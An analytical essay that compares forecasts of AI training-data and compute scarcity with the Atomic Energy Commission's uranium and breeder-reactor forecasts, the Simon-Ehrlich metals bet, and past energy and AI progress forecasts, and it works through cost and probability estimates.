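Paying people to write more text would cost far more than generating it with a model. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing for eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, or about 88 trillion tokens, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At $300 billion, a million tokens would cost about $3,400. Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages for about 9 cents per million tokens. Even if it takes 40 synthetic tokens to replace one human token, as in a small experiment by Kim and colleagues, replacing a million human tokens would cost less than $4.

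Synthetic text is far cheaper than hiring writers, whereas the breeder produced the same electricity as an ordinary reactor for more money. Gwern, in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, adds that training on the output of older models reuses the compute that went into them. But this cost comparison only covers the quantity of text, and rewriting a web page can't supply knowledge that specialists have never written down.

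#### What prices show

Uranium and compute have prices that outsiders can follow, though prices can be misleading. Uranium prices peaked in 1978 because utilities were buying for reactors that many of them never finished. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) connects AI's need for physical resources with a 1980 bet between the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich. Simon bet that five metals of Ehrlich's choice would be cheaper in ten years, after inflation. All five were, and Ehrlich sent him a cheque for $576.07. But the investor Jeremy Grantham later calculated that Simon would have lost on four of the five if the bet had run until 2011. The result depended heavily on the closing date, as it would have in a bet on uranium.

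Data rarely has a public price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas collected 78 deals from announcements, company filings and news reports, and say most others stay private. Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, and News Corp gets more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years. HarperCollins licensed books at $5,000 a title. If a book has 80,000 words, that comes to $50,000 per million tokens, while most web pages cost a developer almost nothing. Buyers also can't judge data without seeing it, and once they see it they could copy it.

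Even a public price would be hard to interpret. Jones and Tonetti point out in *Consumers should own their data* that a perfectly competitive market for data has no equilibrium with positive, finite sales. An extra copy costs nothing, so competing sellers would keep cutting the price. Reddit can charge because it controls access. Its fee might rise because text had become scarcer, or only because courts had become stricter about copying.

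#### Cost, time and losses

If uranium doubled in price, power from a new plant would cost only about 5 per cent more. AI developers probably have similar room to pay more for data. Will Depue estimates that together they pay outside suppliers $7 billion a year, less than Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* also puts outside data spending in the billions and compute in the tens of billions, but mentions guesses that developers use about 20 per cent of their compute to generate data. At Anthropic, that share of compute would cost about 12 cents per dollar of revenue. Doubling the price of compute would add 58 cents per dollar of revenue to Anthropic's costs, and the company was already making an operating loss.

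The AEC expected the breeder to take fifteen years, but it is still not competitive after more than fifty. By contrast, researchers published better ways to filter and repeat web text within about a year of Epoch AI's first forecast. Expert skills, the subject of a dispute described in the publication Transformer, may take much longer to capture. Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He thinks developers would still need months of recordings, the first attempt would fail, and such delays would add up to years.

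Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expects AI to learn from much less data, because people can. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. This shows that such efficient learning is possible, but not when AI might achieve it. Peter McIntyre, whose company makes training tasks for AI developers, says a lack of experts already limits how fast the company can work.

Taxpayers bore most of the cost of the failed Clinch River breeder, because utilities had promised only a fixed sum. If AI companies buy too much compute, their shareholders and lenders will lose first. Litowitz and colleagues argue that electricity customers already subsidise AI companies, because regulation keeps industrial power cheap. Those customers could lose more if utilities build power lines for data centres that never open. Most writers would gain little from a data shortage and lose little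 from a glut. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined 24 major deals and found that only 7 buyers or sellers arranged any payment to the people who created the data.

### Paying for a substitute or for the resource

The AEC responded to its uranium forecast by paying for research on a substitute, the breeder reactor, rather than buying decades of fuel for the reactors it expected. When the forecast failed, the government had lost its research money but wasn't left with a large stockpile of unwanted uranium.

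A forecast of data scarcity can lead a developer to fund research on synthetic data or, as Depue recommends, to buy archives early. Text keeps fairly well, although facts go out of date and licences expire. Both kinds of spending can improve a model even without a shortage, whereas the breeder had little commercial use while uranium was cheap.

Companies that expect compute to become scarce mostly buy compute. They also fund research on efficient algorithms, but they would want those anyway. They are committing much more money than governments spent on breeders, which by a rough count was at least $50 billion in 2007 dollars, or about $80 billion today. Anthropic's purchase commitments of $895 billion are eleven times that, and still more than eight times without those that are conditional or that a party can end. But Anthropic would receive working computers for its money, while the United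 States never got a reactor from its spending on Clinch River.

Those computers lose value quickly. Suppose a chip earns $100 in rent in its first year, its rent falls by a factor of 1.3 each year as newer chips improve, and its owner scraps it after five years. Its lifetime rent is

100 + 77 + 59 + 46 + 35 = $317

If demand arrives two years late and the chip sits idle until then, the owner loses the first $177, or 56 per cent. A utility that buys uranium two years early loses about 14 per cent in interest at the AEC's 7 per cent rate. The utility can lose far more if the price falls, but the uranium will still work as well as when it was bought.

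In practice an owner would rent out a spare chip cheaply rather than leave it idle for two years. Buildings and grid connections also last much longer than chips, and chips don't always lose value on schedule. Rents for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose between 2024 and 2026. The example still shows why timing matters in a compute forecast. A two-year delay takes up a large part of a chip's working life, but hardly changes the value of a uranium mine with decades of ore left.

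The uranium buying of the 1970s is therefore a closer parallel for compute than the breeder, because utilities were buying the resource itself, as buyers of compute do. Buyers and miners lost money in the glut that followed, but later customers got cheaper fuel. A glut of compute could help later users in the same way, though for a shorter time.

The AEC had to predict electricity demand fifty years ahead, but a company that buys chips for immediate use needs to be right about only the next few years. It loses some of that advantage if it signs contracts that run beyond 2030, as about half of Anthropic's do by value.

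### Which of the AEC's errors could recur?

The AEC extended past growth in electricity use far into the future. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) argues that AI is growing so fast that historical precedents are "nearly irrelevant", because growth shortens the life of any stock. The arithmetic is sound, since a non-renewable stock that would last 100 years at constant use lasts only 32 if use grows by 6.3 per cent a year. But the AEC forecast that 6.3 per cent, and at the actual rate of just under 2 per cent the stock would last more than 55 years. An estimate that assumes faster growth depends more on whether that growth continues.

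Epoch AI's data forecast has the same weakness. Villalobos and colleagues fitted a trend to about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024 and found that training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. Disclosed training sets have since grown about 1.4-fold a year, below that range. Half the forecast's weight came from a projection of how much compute developers would have, which allowed for slower growth, but only after about 2030.

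Forecasts of compute demand also extend recent growth, sometimes at tenfold a year. So far developers seem more likely to have ordered too little than too much, and Anthropic had to pay extra for compute at short notice. This is only modestly reassuring, because official forecasts of American nuclear capacity were still rising in 1972, a few years before they collapsed.

The AEC also assumed the same schedule of uranium prices for fifty years. The World Nuclear Association warns that predictions based on present prices, costs and geological knowledge are likely to prove "extremely conservative". Epoch AI made this mistake with text in its 2022 estimate, and its 2024 revision came before the work on rewriting low-quality pages. The revised estimate may therefore still be too low, though one tenfold increase is no reason to expect another.

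Unlike uranium, compute has no fixed stock, but forecasters can similarly underestimate capacity by assuming that a chip will always produce the same amount of useful work. Capacity for running agents, for example, has recently grown much faster than raw compute.

Greater efficiency in reactors and in the wider economy also reduced demand for uranium. Villalobos and colleagues discussed efficiency gains in AI but left them out of their forecast of when data would run short. They cited an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by a factor of about 2.5 each year, but did not know how much of that gain came from using less data.

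Greater efficiency can increase the total use of compute. Uranium was different, partly because it makes up only a small share of the cost of nuclear power. Using 30 per cent less uranium per kilowatt-hour cuts the cost of power from a new plant by about 1.5 per cent, which few customers would notice. Litowitz and colleagues cite a thousandfold fall in the price of a fixed level of AI ability between late 2021 and late 2024, from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens. Some of this came from lower profit margins, but a fall that large makes many new uses affordable. They claim that each tenfold price cut expands the market more than tenfold, but they support this with one example, a cheap model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, and don't measure the effect.

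The AEC's last mistake was to assume that its substitute, the breeder reactor, would arrive on time and at the planned cost. Epoch AI's shortage date doesn't depend on a substitute, and Villalobos and colleagues called the evidence on synthetic data mixed. People who dismiss the shortage are more likely to repeat the AEC's mistake. Ferguson and Levin compare synthetic data with the alternative energy that is replacing fossil fuels, and Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". It largely has in mathematics and programming, but for expert judgement they are relying on a technology that nobody has yet shown to work. Sutskever, who proposed synthetic data as one way past peak data, called it a "big challenge". The AEC had better evidence for its substitute in 1969, because small breeders were already running and the open question was whether commercial ones could compete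 on cost.

AI developers that buy compute rely on suppliers to deliver it, and some of those suppliers, such as Nscale, are small companies that have to borrow to build. If a supplier is two years late, the developer may not have to pay for the missing capacity, but it can lose the customers it had planned to serve. The risk is smaller than with breeder reactors in one respect, because companies already know how to build a working data centre.

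## How much can one failed forecast tell us?

The well-known cases of forecasting are a biased sample. People still write about the breeder because the forecast behind it failed. When a predicted shortage does arrive, buyers pay more for a while, producers expand, and few people check who predicted it. *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* points out that forecasters rarely review their old work.

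Suppose analysts make 100 scarcity forecasts and half of them come true. If historians write about 40 per cent of the failures but only 10 per cent of the successes, they will describe 20 failures and 5 successes. A reader who relies on the histories will think that four scarcity forecasts in five fail.

### One failure as evidence

Even without that bias, one case is weak evidence. Imagine someone who has no idea how often scarcity forecasts come true and considers every share from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. The chance that the next forecast comes true is then

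(forecasts that came true + 1) / (all forecasts + 2)

With no cases to go on, the estimated share of scarcity forecasts that come true is 1/2. After one failure it falls to 1/3, but the new estimate is very uncertain. There is still a one-in-four chance that most scarcity forecasts come true, and the 90 per cent range for the true share runs from 3 to 78 per cent.

Someone who already knows of twenty such forecasts, ten of which came true, also starts at 1/2 (11/22). One more failure lowers the estimate only to 11/23, or 48 per cent. The breeder case should therefore change the estimate most for people who know of no other such forecasts.

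The way historians select which forecasts to describe weakens the evidence further. If they are four times as likely to describe a failure as a success, a reader should expect to read about failures anyway. The same calculation then lowers a prior of 50 per cent to about 40, instead of 33. If historians described only failures, reading about one would not change the estimate.

### The Simon-Ehrlich bet in other decades

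Paul Ehrlich's loss to Julian Simon in their 1980 bet on the prices of five metals is probably the most famous failure of a scarcity forecast. Several researchers have since calculated who would have won in other periods. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) examined every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. *Better lucky than good* (Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski, 2022) treated the bet as a financial contract and simulated it many times, and its result is quoted in *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022). Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?*, which sides with Simon, measured metal prices in hours of work.

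| Rerun | Price measure | Number of periods | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, 10 years | Adjusted for inflation | 99 | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | Adjusted for inflation | 84 | 40.5% |
| *Better lucky than good* | Simulated prices | Many simulations | 37% |
| Human Progress, 10 years | Hours of blue-collar work | 110 | 54.2% |
| Human Progress, without war years | Hours of blue-collar work | 73 | 69.9% |

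The 99 periods overlap heavily. A bet starting in 1998 shares nine of its ten years with one starting in 1999, so a single boom can give Ehrlich many wins. The data cover only ten separate decades. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, so Ehrlich's 61.6 per cent could easily be luck. Kiel and colleagues cite an earlier count in which Simon won five of ten decades.

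The winner also depends on the measure. Wages rose faster than consumer prices over the century, so metals look cheaper in hours of work than in inflation-adjusted dollars. Human Progress left out war years because the original contract would have been void if the United States had been at war when it ended. After Ehrlich lost, he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets on trends such as temperature and cropland per person. Simon declined, and would have lost 11 of them. He preferred to bet on measures of human welfare such as life expectancy, and an analysis quoted in *Truth Serum* finds that he would have clearly won those bets.

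Kiel and colleagues found that 1980 to 1990, the decade of the original bet, was among the 15 worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich's side, while 1998 to 2008 was the best. Someone who cites the bet as proof that scarcity forecasts fail is therefore relying on a decade that happened to favor Simon. Recessions, cartels and speculation also move prices, so neither result shows that the world was running out of metal or that it never could.

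### Energy forecasts for the year 2000

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed long-term forecasts of American energy use. Many forecasts from the 1970s ended in 2000, so their errors were easy to measure. Actual energy use in 2000 was at the very bottom of the range of dozens of forecasts.

The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo put US energy use in 2000 at 201 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). The actual figure was 103. A 1979 forecast by the economists Hudson and Jorgenson was more than 60 per cent too high, even though it got energy prices about right. Craig and colleagues attribute most of the error to forecasters not foreseeing how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil shocks. They also found that forecasters consistently understated their uncertainty.

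These forecasts were demand projections, and they weren't independent of one another. Most forecasters assumed that energy use would keep growing in step with the economy, so one surprise made nearly all of them wrong. If the errors in n forecasts have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasts. With 30 forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. The AEC's 1962 forecast of electricity demand belongs to the same group, and the review uses it as an example of a forecast meant to sell nuclear power plants. Counting the breeder case and the 1970s energy forecasts as separate failures would largely count the same mistake twice.

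Energy forecasts were not always too high, either. In 1963 Resources for the Future projected energy use up to 2000. Actual use grew faster than projected until 1970 and then much more slowly. The two errors had cancelled out by 1980, when the forecast was almost exactly right, but by 2000 it was 37 per cent too high. A 1976 scenario by Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, came very close to the actual total for 2000. But it had energy use falling by then, when actual use was rising, and it included no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than the country used. Checking one number in one year can therefore make a forecast's reasoning look better or worse than it was.

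Some forecasts fail because people act on them. Craig and colleagues consider such a failure a success, since a warning is meant to change what people do. The forecast would still count as an error in a simple tally of which forecasts came true.

### The internet and coal

In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published "Dig More Coal—The PCs Are Coming" in Forbes. According to RMI's *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*, they claimed that the internet used 8 per cent of American electricity in 1998 and would use 50 per cent in 2008. They had written the underlying paper for the Greening Earth Society, which a coal industry association funded. RMI has a side in the dispute too, since Lovins co-founded it.

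Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the 8 per cent figure against measurements of real equipment and found it too high by a factor of about eight (*Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"*, 1999). A later study, described in *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, found that all office equipment, including equipment unrelated to the internet, used about 2 per cent of the country's electricity.

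Most of this error came from the starting estimate. If the internet used 1 per cent of electricity in 1998 and its share grew as fast as Huber and Mills expected, it would have reached about 6 per cent in 2008, not the 50 per cent they forecast. Anyone could have found the error at the time by measuring how much electricity computers used. The AEC's forecast was harder to check because its starting figures were sound and it was wrong about growth.

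Mills still has defenders. *Digital economy increases emissions*, published by the free-market advocacy group CEI, argues that he was broadly right, citing later growth in electronic devices' electricity use, though it does not defend the 8 per cent figure. Data centres now strain some electricity grids, but a utility that had built for 50 per cent by 2008 would have gone bankrupt long before that demand appeared.

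### Shortages that did arrive

Planners at Royal Dutch Shell made one of the better scarcity forecasts. Before 1973 they wrote several oil market scenarios, and in some of them a few producing countries, especially Saudi Arabia, gained enough power to restrict supply. According to Craig and colleagues, this helped the company respond more quickly when the embargo came. The planners had identified how a shortage could happen without having to predict the year.

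California ran short of electricity in 2000 and 2001, even though its energy commission had generally overestimated peak demand. The commission's forecasts since 1988 had mostly been within 5 per cent. A dry winter reduced hydroelectric supplies from the north-west, neighbouring states were using more power, and many power plants shut down at the same time. Utilities had to buy electricity on the spot market, but their customers paid low fixed prices and so had little reason to use less. Loopholes in the market rules also gave suppliers a chance to manipulate prices.

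Both shortages, like those of uranium in the 1970s and memory chips in 2026, happened because producers could not deliver enough in time or had chosen to hold back supply, not because a resource had run out. Forecasts of this kind of shortage may have a better record than forecasts of exhaustion, but four cases chosen because the shortage occurred can't establish that.

### AI forecasts that were too low

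Recent AI forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake to the AEC's. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. The public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated the results most. AI experts underestimated them less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

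Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. Todd writes that AI first solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median estimate, and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

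Not every forecast was too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts with year-end results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7. The forecasts were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, AI Futures Project also judges the 2025 forecasts about right on tests but too low on revenue growth. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

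Revenue matters most for compute, because it helps pay for chips. If people underestimated revenue, they probably also underestimated demand for compute to serve users. The same reasoning doesn't extend to training compute, since outsiders underestimated AI progress in 2026 but overestimated the training compute behind Anthropic's models.

Todd's results don't show that forecasts of compute demand will stay too low. He attributes many of the errors to a speed-up in AI progress after 2024 that forecasters did not expect to last. Like the energy forecasts of the 1970s, these forecasts shared a source of error, so they count as far fewer independent cases than their number suggests. A run of low forecasts can also be followed closely by a very high one, as happened when the AEC raised its projections after the reactor orders of the mid-1960s.

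Fast growth also makes errors build up sooner. Suppose a company expects its need for compute to triple every year, but it only doubles. After four years its forecast will be too high by a factor of

(3 / 2)^4 ≈ 5

The AEC forecast that electricity would grow by 6.3 per cent a year, but actual growth was about 1.9 per cent. At those rates, an error of the same size takes about 38 years to build up. The forecast behind a four-year contract for compute can therefore be as uncertain as the forecast behind a power station planned for several decades.

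### What past errors can and cannot settle

Past forecasts are most useful for deciding how wide a range to give. The official 1972 energy forecast assumed growth of 3.6 per cent a year, about three times the rate that followed, and the AEC's error was similar. If a shortage is forecast to be four years away and growth turns out to be a third as fast as assumed, the shortage will be twelve years away instead. Todd's AI forecast erred in the other direction. In August 2025 he expected models to score 97 per cent on FrontierMath in 2030, but they reached 94 per cent about thirteen months later, roughly a quarter of the time he had allowed. With an error of that size, a shortage forecast to be four years away would arrive in one.

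A range of one to twelve years is probably too wide for a typical forecast, because it comes from unusually large errors. A better range would come from a complete series of forecasts, recorded in advance and scored whatever the result. The US government's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (EIA, 2026) does this for energy by comparing past projections with what happened. Nobody has a comparably long series for training data or compute.

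Past errors can't show whether a particular forecast is too early or too late. In 1977 the breeder's critics found the fault in the government's demand forecast by asking for the analysis behind it, and the Berkeley researchers measured computers. Both groups learned more from these details than they could have from a list of earlier failures.

A detailed model may add little to the assumptions its builders started with. Craig and colleagues describe a study of world energy by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis that took years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting researcher, reproduced its results almost exactly from some of its main assumptions, using a hand calculator.

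Direct evidence can outweigh a difference in starting views. Suppose that sold-out listings and rising rents for old chips are six times as likely when compute is scarce as when it is plentiful. Someone who starts with a one-in-three estimate of scarcity has odds of 1 to 2, which become 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, after seeing this evidence. Someone who starts at 48 per cent ends at 85 per cent. Both now think compute is probably scarce, so it hardly matters how much weight each gave to the breeder case. The starting estimate matters much more for a forecast of shortage in 2030, because there are no rents to observe yet.
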